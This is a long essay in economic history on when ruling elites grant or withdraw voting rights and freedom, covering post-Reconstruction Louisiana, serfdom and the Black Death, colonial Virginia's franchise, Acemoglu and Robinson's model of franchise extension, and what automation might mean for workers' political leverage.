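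Black registration in Louisiana stayed high for twenty years after federal troops left in 1877, but being registered did not mean having a free choice. Governor Murphy Foster's party routinely used fraud and bribery, and in 1896 he ran on white supremacy yet won his largest majorities in the parishes with the most Black voters. Black voters could still decide an election when the white vote was divided, as it was that year, when Republicans joined with the Populists (a party of poor farmers) and discontented sugar growers to oppose Foster.

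Louisiana's legislature passed new registration laws, and in 1898 a convention wrote a new constitution. To register, men had to prove that they could read and write or owned property worth $300, and voters had to pay a poll tax. A "grandfather clause" excused men from the literacy and property tests if they, their fathers or their grandfathers had been entitled to vote on or before 1 January 1867, when Black men in the state could not vote.

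| Registered voters in Louisiana | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| 1888 | 127,923 | 126,884 |
| January 1897 | 130,344 | 164,088 |
| 1898, before the new constitution | 12,902 | 74,133 |
| March 1900 | 5,320 | 125,437 |

The figures for early 1898 come from 64 Parishes' *Louisiana Constitution of 1898* and the others from Wisdom. Most of the fall came before the convention met, so its delegates were elected by an electorate that the legislature had already cut by about 70 per cent. By 1910 only 730 Black men were registered, less than half of one per cent of those old enough to vote.

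Poor whites also lost the vote. The grandfather clause restored it to many of them, but nearly 39,000 fewer whites were registered in 1900 than in 1897. *The Political Economy of Segregated Schools* reports that, across the South as a whole, turnout fell by 62 per cent among Black voters and 26 per cent among white voters after such restrictions. Equality among whites became more limited once poor whites started voting against the planters' party.

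Naidu's *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* estimates who gained where Black people lost the vote. Black schools in those places had 10 to 23 per cent fewer teachers per child, while the ratio in white schools did not change significantly. Farmland became 3.5 per cent more valuable even though the Black population fell by 4 per cent. In Naidu's model, these changes amount to a loss for Black workers of at least 15 per cent of a year's income and a gain for landowners of 12 per cent. The last two figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that landowners still had much to gain from controlling workers who were legally free.

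### Being needed was not enough

In Louisiana, most Black voters lost the vote while planters still needed Black workers. This contradicts a simple rule that Athens and the South might seem to support, that people could vote if others needed their work or their soldiering, unless they were in bondage. Planters needed Black field workers in 1860, in 1888 and in 1910, decades before cotton-picking machines became common, but over that period the number of Black voters rose from none to about 128,000 and then fell to 730. The value of their labour cannot explain such swings. Control of the troops, the courts and the registration offices had changed. Workers have leverage only if they can withhold their work, and violence and the law made that very dangerous for Black Southerners.

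Freedom did not guarantee the vote either. Metics were free, and foreigners rowed in the Athenian fleet, but neither group could vote on where it was sent. Citizen women in Athens and white women in the South worked but could not vote.

A weaker version of the rule still holds. The ordinary men who could vote were men whom the elite needed or had reason to fear. This is clearest in Athens. In Virginia, political equality among whites grew as planters relied less on poor whites as field hands. This supports the explanation based on the elite's stake in control, since planters who had slaves lost most of their reason to keep other Englishmen in service. But Virginia's small farmers had land and guns of their own, and the planters still needed them, along with the rest of white society, to keep watch over the slaves.

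Athens paid a small daily pension to poor citizens who were too disabled to work, as Aristotle records, and they remained citizens and voters. But they were a small minority, and the city depended on the rest. In both Athens and the South, the electorate as a whole worked or fought. Louisiana denied the vote even to white men if they lived on public support, which is a discouraging sign for an electorate that does neither.

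### Machines in place of slaves

In *Politics*, Aristotle linked slavery to the lack of automatic tools. He wrote that masters would not need slaves if "the shuttle would weave and the plectrum touch the lyre" with no hand to guide them. He took the idea from myths about self-moving statues and tripods and used it to explain why households needed slaves, not to predict that they could one day do without them. He also remarked that masters who could leave their slaves to a steward spent their time on philosophy or politics.

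Together these passages suggest a hopeful future in which machines are the slaves and every human being is a citizen. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson called this "digital Athens". His co-author Andrew McAfee explained the phrase in an interview with MIT Technology Review, *When Machines Do Your Job* (2012). McAfee said Athenians had the leisure for democracy and art largely because slaves did the work, and machines could now do it instead. He saw no sign of this yet, since the best-paid people were working longer hours and too much of other people's leisure was unemployment. Joi Ito (2016) also hoped that a world without work as we know it might look like Athens under Pericles, but he noted that the city had many slaves and asked whether machines might need rights.

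Much of the leisure in Athens came from slavery. A loom that runs by itself could provide leisure without anyone being excluded from citizenship, and its owner would have no workers to hold down.

Athenians debated something like a citizens' dividend. In 483 BC the state made a profit of a hundred talents from its silver mines, where slaves did most of the digging, and some speakers wanted to divide the money among the people. The politician Themistocles persuaded the Athenians to build a hundred warships instead. These needed about 17,000 rowers, so the wealth that slaves had produced made the city depend more on its poor citizens.

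"Digital Athens" leaves out that the citizens who governed Athens were mostly working men, and that the city could not have defended itself without them. The leisured masters Aristotle describes in *Politics* were a small minority, and he wrote elsewhere in the book that the best state would not admit manual workers to citizenship. If machines could both weave and fight, poor citizens would lose the leverage that the rowers used in 411 BC.

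In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but not modern living standards, because free clay pots and carts could improve their lives only so much. A fully automated modern economy would be far richer and could in principle share its output widely. But Brynjolfsson argues that people whose labour was no longer needed would be in a weak position to stop those who controlled the technology from later taking their share away.

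## When workers are scarce, do they gain votes or lose their freedom?

When workers were scarce, they often lost their freedom. This is surprising if people lose power when nobody needs their work, because one might then expect scarcity to give them more. In 1550 Russian peasants could still leave one landowner for another, and landowners competed for them, but a hundred years later they were serfs. European colonists brought slaves to Caribbean islands whose populations had collapsed, and the late Roman Empire barred farmers from leaving their land as the countryside emptied.

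Elsewhere scarcity had the opposite result. Serfdom declined in western Europe after the Black Death, and early Virginia, which badly needed workers, apparently let even indentured servants vote. Scarcity makes each worker more valuable to an employer, which strengthens the worker's bargaining position but also gives the employer more reason to prevent bargaining.

### Free land and the origins of serfdom

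Domar's explanation of serfdom starts from a country with enough good land for everyone. A landowner there would have to pay free workers almost everything they produced, as on the first estate in the earlier example. Such a country will consist mostly of family farms, as the American North did.

Suppose the government wants a class of landowners who do not work. It can allow only them to own land, so that peasants have to work for them. But as long as peasants can move, landowners will compete for them, which keeps pay nearly as high as before. Landowners can live off their estates only if the government also stops peasants from moving. Domar concluded that a country could have any two of "free land, free peasants and non-working landowners", but never all three.

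This strong version of the argument leaves out capital, skill and differences between soils. An owner with unusually fertile land can pay workers what they would earn on their own farms and still make a profit, so a few estates will survive among the family farms. The argument also does not determine which two of the three a country will have, because that depends on the government.

From the late fifteenth century Russia's government was at war much of the time, and taxes could not pay for the large armies it needed. It therefore gave land to soldiers, known as servitors, who were supposed to live off the work of the peasants there. After Russia began to conquer the Volga valley in 1552, peasants left the centre of the country for better soil, and the servitors ran short of workers. Great lords lured away many of those who remained by offering privileges and protection.

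Landowners therefore disagreed about whether peasants should be free to move. The great lords were winning the competition and wanted it to continue, while the servitors wanted the government to stop it. Ivan the Terrible and the civil wars that began in 1598 broke much of the great lords' power, and the government still needed the servitors to fight. When leaders of the gentry's militia negotiated in 1610 and 1611 to put a Polish prince on the Moscow throne, they asked for a clause forbidding peasants to move. Even villages had reason to object when a family left, because the remaining households had to pay its taxes until the next census.

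Serfdom can persist even where free people work better. Suppose that a free worker produces 130 and is paid 110, while a serf produces 100 and costs the owner 30. Freeing the serf would add 30 to output but 80 to the owner's wage bill, so the owner will refuse even though the country would be richer. New technology can make forced labour more profitable. Domar's example is the cotton gin, a machine for cleaning cotton, which greatly increased the profits of slavery in the American South.

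### Higher prices and better alternatives

The Black Death is a problem for Domar's argument. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) summarises this objection from the economic historians Postan, North and Thomas. The plague left fewer workers for the same amount of land, yet serfdom declined, because peasants could take over empty farms or find work in the towns.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky built both possibilities into one model. An employer decides how much to spend on coercion and offers the worker a payment for a good result. Greater effort makes a good result more likely, so the employer has to pay more often. Threats lower the payment the worker will accept, which saves the employer the most when the worker is trying hardest. Employers therefore use more coercion when they have more to gain from effort.

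Let *P* be the price of the product, *x* the amount a successful worker produces, and *u* the value of the worker's outside option. The incentive to coerce depends on the gap between *Px* and *u*. A shortage of workers raises *Px* because less of the product reaches the market and its price goes up, and it raises *u* because other employers pay more. Coercion increases if the gap widens and decreases if it narrows, as these invented numbers illustrate.

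| | Before the shortage | Shortage, good alternatives | Shortage, poor alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a good result (*Px*) | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Worker's outside option (*u*) | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| Gap | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| Effect on coercion | – | falls | rises |

A runaway who will probably end up with another coercive employer gains little by escaping, so coercion on one estate makes it easier to coerce workers on the next. Scarcity might also favour freedom even when prices and outside options stay the same. If employers have to pay for guards before they know whether they will find any workers, a shortage raises the cost of guarding each worker they do find.

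The model takes the cost of coercion as given, although in practice it depends on laws, courts and police. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that a full account would have to explain when employers can use the state to coerce workers.

### The Black Death in western and eastern Europe

Between 1347 and 1351 the Black Death killed perhaps 30 to 60 per cent of Europe's people and left the land and buildings intact. In western Europe wages rose and stayed high for about 250 years, and lords gave up many of the services that peasants had owed them. In much of eastern Europe, serfdom later became harsher. The historian Robert Brenner pointed out that the population had fallen there too, and he rejected the idea that the ratio of land to workers explains serfdom.

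Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model can fit the history of both halves of Europe. In the west, peasants' outside options probably improved a great deal. In the east, strong western demand for grain kept up the value of farm work, and peasants had few towns to escape to, most of them weak. This reading is plausible, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky did not test it.

Evidence from German cities supports the claim about towns. *Political Competition and Economic Divergence* compares otherwise similar cities along historic borders. After the plague, construction and manufacturing in the east fell by a third relative to earlier trends and to the west. Local self-government advanced in western cities but not in eastern ones. These differences appeared before eastern and western farming diverged, which is the order we would expect if weak towns helped landlords tighten serfdom. They also suggest that eastern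 towns were weak partly for political reasons. Klein and Ogilvie (2018) tested Domar's hypothesis on Bohemia and concluded that economic fundamentals helped shape serfdom, although politics and other factors could affect it too.

Domar conceded that his hypothesis did little to explain what happened in England, and offered a political explanation instead. To bring serfdom back, English landowners would have had to unite to press the government for it. But the plague had hit some estates harder than others. Landowners who had lost most of their peasants wanted other landowners' peasants to be free to come to them, while those who had lost few wanted to stop peasants from moving. Under Richard II, at the end of the fourteenth century, the government did pass laws against workers, probably under pressure from smaller landowners. Domar thought these laws half-hearted, and they did not work. England's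 smaller landowners wanted much the same help from the government as Russia's servitors later did, but they did not get it.

The number of deaths probably affected how well landowners could cooperate. An owner who has lost a tenth of his workers can manage without poaching from the neighbours and can afford to guard the rest. An owner who has lost half may see the harvest rot in the fields, and will take in runaways despite any agreement with the neighbours. Once a few owners do this, the agreement collapses. A moderate shortage could therefore strengthen serfdom where a severe one would destroy it. In the German lands, the plague was often devastating in the west and south-west and much milder in the east, so its severity may explain part of what economists attribute to grain prices and weak towns.

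### Plague deaths and German elections

If Moore was right that labour-repressive landlords obstruct democracy, places where serfdom faded early should have developed different politics from places where it lasted. Germany is a good place to look for such differences because plague deaths varied widely between areas, and Germans lived in many separate states until 1871, so local customs could survive.

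In Germany's 1871 national parliamentary election, held under the same rules everywhere, the Conservative Party won much less support in districts that the plague had hit hard more than five centuries earlier. The party defended the privileges of the landed nobility and rejected popular democracy. One measure of an area's exposure to the plague adds up the death rates in surrounding towns, giving much more weight to nearby ones. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, the party's vote share was 11 to 14 percentage points lower, depending on how the calculation weights distant towns and whether it adjusts for geography.

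Land was also more equally divided in these districts. The Gini coefficient of landholding, which runs from 0 (all holdings are equal) to 1 (one owner has everything), was 0.04 to 0.06 lower for the same difference in exposure. Between 1871 and 1912, these districts also had fewer formal disputes over elections, which typically arose when local elites broke the rules.

Researchers have also found evidence of some of the intermediate steps. Among 325 German towns, those more exposed to the plague were more likely to introduce elections for mayors, councils or other local offices between 1300 and 1500, although usually only men with property could vote. This result weakens after adjusting for geography and town size before the plague, partly because fewer towns have the necessary records. In Prussia in the 1810s, areas that had suffered more from the plague had proportionally fewer large estates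 and farm servants, many of whom had recently been serfs.

The pattern was still present at the end of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first full democracy. Areas with one standard deviation more exposure had, on average, a Nazi vote share 2 to 3 percentage points lower in 1930 and 3 to 9 points lower in July 1932.

Treating these differences as effects of the plague means assuming that its severity was close to random. It was not random overall, because rats and their fleas travelled with merchants, and trading towns might have developed freer politics anyway. The calculations therefore adjust for distance from the sea, rivers, major ports and medieval trading cities, and for how urban each area was in 1300. A harder problem is that mild plague and large estates were both concentrated in the north-east, so anything else that set the region apart during the next five centuries could have produced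 the same pattern. The main results hold after separate adjustments for Prussian rule and for pre-plague borders, which makes such an explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

The German evidence is also of little use for explaining how people obtained the vote, because by 1871 men in the east and west already had equal votes in national elections. The regions differed in how men used their votes and how free they were to do so when a landlord was watching.

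### Using the vote to attract workers

Britain's American colonies offer more direct evidence on voting rights. In *Labour markets and representative institutions*, Nikolova (2011) collected the rules on who could vote in thirteen colonies from their foundation to the American Revolution. The study's theory is that colonial elites extended the vote when they needed to attract workers and restricted it when they no longer did.

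Good Authority's *Democracy weakens when workers have less power* (2017) explains why a poor migrant might have cared about voting. The voyage cost a typical English migrant more than half a year's income. Many paid for it with years of indentured service, and their contracts often promised them land or goods at the end. But once a servant arrived, the master could refuse this final payment or try to extend the term. Colonial assemblies controlled the laws on such contracts. If servants and former servants helped elect the assembly, masters would find it harder to change the terms, and migrants would have more reason to trust the original promise.

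Southern planters needed many workers to grow tobacco and rice, and the climate killed many newcomers. In the North, families came willingly to grow wheat on small farms, and their children supplied most of the extra labour. The South had the wider franchise at first, as we would expect if colonies used the vote to attract workers. Colonies with many more men than women, which could not count on births to supply workers, also tended to have fewer restrictions on voting. In 1624 Virginia had nearly five men for every woman, and men did not need property to vote. Eighteenth-century Connecticut had almost two men for every woman and required voters to own land, pay taxes, be of good character and have no serious criminal record.

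The southern colonies had restricted voting less than the northern ones, but they restricted it more after planters began to buy large numbers of slaves. Nikolova estimated that when labour scarcity fell by ten percentage points, the franchise became over 8 per cent less inclusive in the short run and close to 20 per cent in the long run. *Destined for Democracy?* (2015), the published version, reports that colonies which relied on white migrants had better representative institutions than those which relied on slaves, even after checks for inequality and other explanations.

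No good records of wages or vacancies exist, so Nikolova measured scarcity by the percentage of a colony's population that was Black, treating a higher percentage as less scarcity. The estimates therefore show how the franchise changed as slaves became available, which is narrower than the effect of scarcity in general. Slavery could have changed voting rules for reasons unrelated to scarcity, for example by making whites more anxious about race. The northern colonies also had motives unrelated to labour. The Puritans who founded Massachusetts restricted the vote to church members because they wanted a godly government, and would probably have done so however scarce workers were.

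### How Virginia's franchise shrank

Nikolova and Nikolova (2016), in *Suffrage, Labour Markets and Coalitions in Colonial Virginia*, followed one colony's voting rules for more than 150 years.

| From | Who could vote in Virginia |
|---|---|
| 1619 | all adult men, apparently including servants |
| 1655 | householders, with one vote per family |
| 1656 | all free men |
| 1658 | free men who paid taxes and lived in the colony |
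| 1670 | householders and landowners |
| 1699 | landowners, except Catholics |
| 1705 | landowners living in the colony, except Catholics and, in practice, anyone who was not white |
| 1736 | white non-Catholics with 100 acres, or 25 acres and a house, or a house and plot in a town |

The table leaves out some short-lived changes and a few years without an elected assembly. Historians have disagreed about the first row, because the early proclamations gave the vote to "the Inhabitants" without defining the term. A 1646 law suggests that servants could vote, since it fined people who stayed away from elections but exempted servants.

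The Virginia Company, which ran the colony until 1624, thought representation would attract settlers. Its treasurer, Sandys, offered them land and a vote, and more than 3,500 people came within three years, nearly twice as many as in the previous ten. But they might have come for the land alone. The clearest evidence that the vote itself mattered to migrants is that a group of skilled Polish workers decided to stay in Virginia because the colony had given them the vote.

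Until the mid-1670s the assembly passed many laws on masters and servants, sometimes six in a year. Some required masters to provide decent food, clothing and lodging, and a 1642 law let servants complain to a local official about harsh treatment. Others punished servants who ran away. After the assembly took the vote from landless men, it passed far fewer such laws and spent more time on the tobacco trade. This fits the idea that servants had needed the vote to protect their contracts, although there were also fewer servants to legislate about.

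Slave labour cannot explain the early restrictions, because in 1680, ten years after the assembly limited voting to householders and landowners, Black people were still only a little over 5 per cent of the population. Nikolova and Nikolova point instead to changes that had already made servants easier to find or less necessary. Newcomers were surviving longer, and from 1651 England restricted the colonies' trade, which reduced the demand for tobacco workers. Many former servants had also acquired land and now shared interests with the large planters. In the 1670 law, the assembly justified taking the vote from other freed servants by claiming that they had "little interest in the country", meaning little stake in it.

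The later restrictions coincide much better with the growth of slavery. By 1700 more than a quarter of Virginia's people were Black. The colony gained perhaps 1,500 to 2,000 new servants a year in the late seventeenth century, but only about 100 a year early in the eighteenth. Small farmers who had never been able to afford a servant could now buy a slave, and they joined the large planters in supporting a franchise based on land. This helps reconcile the narrowing franchise with Morgan's account of growing equality among white Virginians, because small landowners gained influence over the great planters while white men without land lost the vote.

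Nikolova and Nikolova also estimated that a rise of ten percentage points in the Black share of the population was associated with an 8.9 per cent fall in an index of how open the franchise was. But the calculation requires figures on landlessness, which begin only in 1682, so it leaves out the period when servants could vote and all earlier restrictions.

The paper's long-run estimate of 16.7 per cent appears to be an arithmetical error. It should equal the short-run effect divided by 1 minus 0.947, which is about 168 per cent. That fall would be larger than the full range between Virginia's most open and most restrictive election rules, so the direction of the link is more credible than its estimated size.

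People who lost the vote in Virginia could move to newer colonies such as Pennsylvania and Delaware, which had more liberal voting rules and better opportunities. Migration to Virginia also declined, but estimates differ on when. One shows arrivals from England falling from 18,500 in the 1650s to 7,600 in the 1660s, while another, based on land claims, shows almost no fall until the 1670s. Either decline could reflect lower demand for servants rather than the loss of voting rights.

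### Frontier states and Prussian estates

After independence, new American states competed for settlers in a similar way. The economic historians Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff argued that frontier states adopted a wide franchise partly because they were short of people. They had plenty of land, which would be worth more once settlers arrived, and a white man who disliked the terms in one state could move on to the next. Most of these states let white men vote without owning property, while several of the original thirteen still required it. The competition did not help free Black men, whom many of the new states did not want to attract and barred from voting.

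Scarcity could also let workers who already had the vote cast it more freely. Mares found that Prussian landowners were more willing to accept a secret ballot when they could not easily replace a worker they evicted.

The economists Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson, cited by Nikolova and Nikolova, found that landlords in Chile controlled the votes of the workers living on their estates until the country introduced a secret ballot in 1958. These workers had fairly good conditions, and many migrant labourers would have been glad to replace them, so a landlord could credibly threaten to dismiss them.

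### Who could leave, and who could stop them

In Virginia, the same shortage of workers brought English servants the vote and Africans lifelong slavery. English workers came only if they chose to, and they could go to London, Ireland or another colony instead. Traders brought Africans by force, and the colony's laws helped masters keep them. Once planters could buy enslaved Africans, they had less reason to make concessions to English workers.

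Workers gain from having somewhere to go only if employers cannot stop them from leaving. Employers must cooperate to do that, because any one landowner can profit by hiring a neighbour's runaways. Russian peasants could go to the Volga, and so many went that the servitors demanded serfdom. The state eventually enforced it, which the servitors could not have done among themselves. In England landowners disagreed, and the state made only a feeble attempt to stop workers from leaving. Virginia's assembly could take away a free man's vote, but it had no authority in Pennsylvania and could not stop that colony from admitting him.

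This also explains how the same region could offer workers rights in one century and take them away in another. In the twelfth century, lords in eastern Europe wanted skilled German migrants and granted them more political rights than local people had, and more than German law gave them at home. Some centuries later, lords there tied peasants to their estates. Workers were valuable in both periods, but the Germans could have stayed at home, while the later peasants had few towns to go to and faced landlords who had the state on their side. Nikolova and Nikolova accept that a shortage of labour does not always help and may have made politics worse in Africa.

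Even where scarcity kept workers free, it rarely brought them the vote. English peasants escaped serfdom after the Black Death, but most of their male descendants could not vote in parliamentary elections until the nineteenth century. Voting rights were useful for attracting workers only where an elected assembly already existed and the elite had to persuade strangers to come. In Virginia those rights did not outlast the planters' need for servants. Landless free men recovered the vote for a few months in 1676, during Bacon's Rebellion, when many of them were in arms against the governor.

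## Why would a ruling class ever share power?

Virginia's planters offered the vote to people they hoped to attract. Most ruling classes didn't need to attract workers, because their workers already lived there and often had nowhere better to go. Yet in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the elites of Britain, Sweden and other western countries gave the vote to large numbers of poorer men, who could then use it to tax the elites.

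In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed that elites extended the vote to prevent revolutions, because the poor would not have trusted a smaller concession. Much later work on the economics of democracy builds on or disputes this theory, and some forecasts about AI rely on it.

### A threat that passes

In ordinary years the poor cannot easily threaten their rulers, because a revolt needs many people to act together. A failed harvest, an economic slump or a lost war can make revolt easier for a while. The elite can then use force, offer to tax itself and pay the poor, or extend the vote.

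Paying the poor is better for the elite than sharing power, because the elite can stop paying. The poor know that they can revolt this year but probably won't be able to next year, when the elite will still be in charge and will have no reason to keep paying. So they weigh payments that may end with the crisis against a revolt that would take the wealth of the rich for good. If the payments are not worth enough, the elite has to crush the revolt or offer something that lasts beyond the crisis. The vote lasts, because a poor majority can use it to set taxes even in years when it could not overthrow anyone.

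Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) compares this with the English revolution of 1688. Parliament removed James II with the help of a Dutch army, but it could not count on that army to return whenever a king broke his word. So while it was strong, Parliament changed the rules to secure regular sittings and control over taxes.

What happened in Louisiana gives reason to doubt that a vote is much safer than a promise. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that it is, because people build organisations around elections and will fight to keep them. After the Reform Act of 1867, for example, Britain's Conservatives and Liberals set up clubs and networks of organisers across the country, which also made it easier for voters to act together.

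In later work they were less confident. Acemoglu's lecture slides, *Political Economy of Institutions and Development* (2024), treat the South after the Civil War as a prime example of an elite that lost formal power but kept control by other means. Because an elite has few members, each gains enough from controlling the state to make spending money on that control worthwhile. In the simplest version of this later model, when democracy strengthens the citizens, the elite increases its spending just enough to cancel the effect.

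### The model in numbers

The 2006 book reduces the theory to a short calculation. The rich are a fraction *d* of the population and receive a share *s* of all income. The government can tax everyone's income at the same rate *t*, and it pays out the proceeds in equal amounts to everybody. Taxation also wastes a fraction *C*(*t*) of the country's income, and each increase in the rate wastes more than the last. Left to themselves, the rich choose no tax at all. The poor want to raise the rate until

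*C*′(*t*) = (*s* − *d*) / (1 − *d*).

The left side is the extra waste from a slightly higher tax. The right side is the gap between a poor person's income and the average income, as a fraction of the average. The further the poor fall below the average income, the more waste they will accept.

Suppose a country has a hundred people and a total income of 10,000, and ten of the people are rich, so *d* is 0.1. Let *C*(*t*) be *t*²/2, so *C*′(*t*) = *t*. If the rich receive half of all income, the poor want a tax of 0.4/0.9, or 44 per cent. If the rich receive 95 per cent, the poor want a tax of 94 per cent. In a version of the model where the poor live on wages and the rich on land and capital, 1 − *s* is the labour share, so the two columns below show an economy before and after labour loses most of its value.

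| | Labour share 50% | Labour share 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Rich person's income without a tax | 500 | 950 |
| Poor person's income without a tax | 56 | 6 |
| Tax rate the poor would choose | 44% | 94% |
| Rich person's income under democracy | 312 | 103 |
| Poor person's income under democracy | 65 | 50 |
| Share of income the rich lose to democracy | 38% | 89% |
| Poor person's income after a revolt that destroys 45% of output | 61 | 61 |

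After a successful revolt, the poor divide whatever is left and the rich get nothing. The poor therefore gain from revolt whenever *s* is larger than the fraction of income that revolt destroys. In the first column, revolt would raise a poor person's income from 56 to 61. Suppose the elite offers the 44 per cent tax without the vote, and the poor think there is an even chance that it will keep its word. That offer is worth about 60.5, slightly less than revolt, while the vote is worth 65. Unless the elite is prepared to use force, it has to give them the vote.

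This outcome depends on inequality being neither too low nor too high. With the same invented numbers, and with repression costing the rich half their income, the poor have no reason to revolt if the rich receive less than 45 per cent of all income. Between 45 and about 49 per cent, promises are enough to prevent revolt. Between about 49 and 58 per cent, the rich concede the vote. Above that, the poor would gain more from revolt than from the vote, so the rich repress them. Acemoglu and Robinson use this pattern to explain why Singapore, which they describe as fairly equal, faced little pressure for democracy, and why the rulers of El Salvador and apartheid South Africa relied on force for so long.

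A falling labour share gives both sides more reason to fight. In the second column, the rich would give up as much as 89 per cent of their income to repress the poor rather than accept democracy. On its own, this would strongly support the fear that democracy cannot survive once labour loses its value. But the poor also have far more to gain from revolt, which would now raise their income by about 55 instead of 5. Who wins depends on whether a revolt can succeed and how much it costs to put one down. The basic model assumes the answers to both questions. An attempted revolt always succeeds unless the elite represses it, and repression always works. If the poor had no chance of winning, the elite could ignore them however unequal the society was.

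In this model, the poor threaten to seize what the rich have, which they could do even if nobody wanted their work. Acemoglu and Robinson mention strikes as one way to put pressure on an elite and note that wars arm citizens, but the calculation would be the same without either.

The same reasoning applies to coups against an existing democracy. Voters who fear a coup can offer to keep taxes low, but if the danger is temporary, the rich may not believe them, for the same reason that the poor did not believe the rich. In the second column, suppose voters offer to abolish the tax and the rich think there is an even chance that voters will keep their promise. A coup would still be worth attempting if it cost the rich less than about 45 per cent of their income.

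Real voters would not necessarily choose a tax of 94 per cent. Acemoglu's lectures cite a 2013 study he co-wrote, which found that democracies collect more tax than other governments but that their effect on inequality is much smaller or absent. One possible reason is that the middle class directs much of the spending to itself. If elites know this, they have less reason to fear democracy than the model implies, and the poor can expect to gain less from it.

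### Land, factories and money that can leave

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that repression does more damage to factories than to farmland, because industry depends on skilled staff, suppliers and buyers. Suppose that putting down a revolt would ruin 10 per cent of the land or 80 per cent of the factories. Where the labour share is 50 per cent, an elite of landowners would lose about 5 per cent of its income by repressing the poor, far less than the 38 per cent it would lose to voters. An elite of factory owners would lose about 55 per cent and would do better to concede the vote. This is another reason, besides their need for cheap workers, why landowners might resist democracy longer than industrialists.

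The difference disappears when labour is worth very little. With a labour share of 5 per cent, factory owners would lose about 78 per cent of their income under repression and 89 per cent under democracy, so they too would choose repression.

In the working paper *Democracy and Inequality* (2001), the political scientist Carles Boix concluded that democracy is more likely where incomes are more equal and where more of the country's capital is mobile, because in both cases the rich have less to lose by sharing power. Voters can tax land or an oil well very heavily because the owner cannot move it, but if they tax mobile capital at the same rate, its owners will take it elsewhere.

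The effect can be large. If, in the second column, all the capital would leave once the tax went above 20 per cent, democracy would cost the rich 18 per cent of their income instead of 89, and they might well tolerate it. But a poor voter would end up with 22 instead of 50. Mobile wealth therefore makes the vote easier for the rich to concede but less valuable to the poor, and Acemoglu and Robinson point out that revolution is harder to prevent where democracy can do little for the poor.

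Boix disagrees with Acemoglu and Robinson about very equal countries. Boix argues that equality makes democracy easier because nobody stands to lose much. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an equal country may never become democratic, because its people are not unhappy enough to threaten their rulers.

### Did fear of revolt widen the British franchise?

Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and Acemoglu and Robinson find unrest before each reform. They also show that Parliament could put off reform when the country was calm. In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to introduce another reform to keep radicalism from reviving, but the House of Commons saw no need for it. After a sharp slump and riots in London's Hyde Park in 1866, Parliament passed one within about a year.

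Acemoglu and Robinson reject the idea that parties were simply looking for new supporters. The Conservatives passed the 1867 Act and lost the next election. The Act had also increased the number of voters by 145 per cent in the towns but only 45 per cent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong. Changing moral beliefs do not explain the timing well either, because Swedish and German elites could read the same Enlightenment authors as British ones and held out for longer. They make a large exception for women, who are half of all adults. They attribute British women's right to vote mostly to changed social values, and reason that it did not threaten the rich with much redistribution.

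One of Acemoglu and Robinson's best-known pieces of evidence is weak. They quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who carried the 1832 Reform Act, as saying that the principle of his reform was to "prevent the necessity of revolution". Martin Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, checked the parliamentary record and found that they had joined remarks from different occasions. Osborne argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a complete change in the electoral system, including universal suffrage, and not an uprising. On that reading, Grey was still making a small concession to avoid a larger one, but the quotation no longer shows that he feared violence.

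Better evidence comes from the Swing riots, a rural uprising that broke out between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. Farm labourers smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work and demanded higher wages. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and found that constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform in 1831.

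That election greatly increased support for reform in the Commons. In March 1831 the first reform bill had passed its main vote by 302 to 301, and the government then lost a vote on one of the details. After the election a new bill passed by 136 votes. Only about 344,000 people could vote, so the people whose minds the riots changed were also the people who had to share power. The rioters might have chosen places that already leaned towards reform, but Aidt and Franck calculate that unmeasured differences between constituencies would have to matter about two and a half times as much as the measured ones to explain away the result. They cannot easily tell whether fear or sympathy changed voters' minds, because a voter who watched hungry labourers riot might have concluded that the system was dangerous or that it was unjust.

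The Swing rioters were poor, numerous and partly replaceable by machines, so they had little to gain by withholding their work. They still influenced an election in which they could not vote. The 1832 Act raised the electorate to 813,000, but it left out about 23 million people, including the rioters.

A writer in the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a radical newspaper, predicted this in November 1831. In an article that Osborne reprints, the writer imagines a rich man who owes twenty men a sovereign each. He pays the five strongest and cleverest in full and asks them to keep the other fifteen away. Acemoglu and Robinson's simplest model cannot represent such a bargain because it has only rich and poor, although a later chapter of their book adds a middle class.

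Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution led to pre-emptive reform in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa as well as in Britain. For Africa, they studied riots caused by drought, which governments don't control. In an account republished as Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015), they estimate that these riots raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. Drought also impoverishes governments and drives people into cities, so riots may not account for the whole effect.

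Aidt and Peter Jensen related the share of adults who could vote in European countries to revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. A revolution nearby frightens an elite, but it also spreads ideas and gives reformers an example to follow, so this test separates the effects of fear and persuasion less well than the one on English riots.

### When unrest is frequent

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people who threaten their rulers often can take longer to win the vote than people who do so rarely. If the poor can revolt in most years, they can believe the elite's promise to pay them, because the elite will have to keep paying in most years. The elite then keeps its power. It has to share power only when threats are serious but rare.

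Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century while Britain and France extended the vote. The comparison is a little awkward because German men could already vote for the national parliament, although it could not appoint ministers. South Korea and Taiwan fit better. With communists nearby in power or close to it, South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in 1949 and Taiwan about a quarter over the next few years. Both societies stayed fairly equal and became democracies only decades later.

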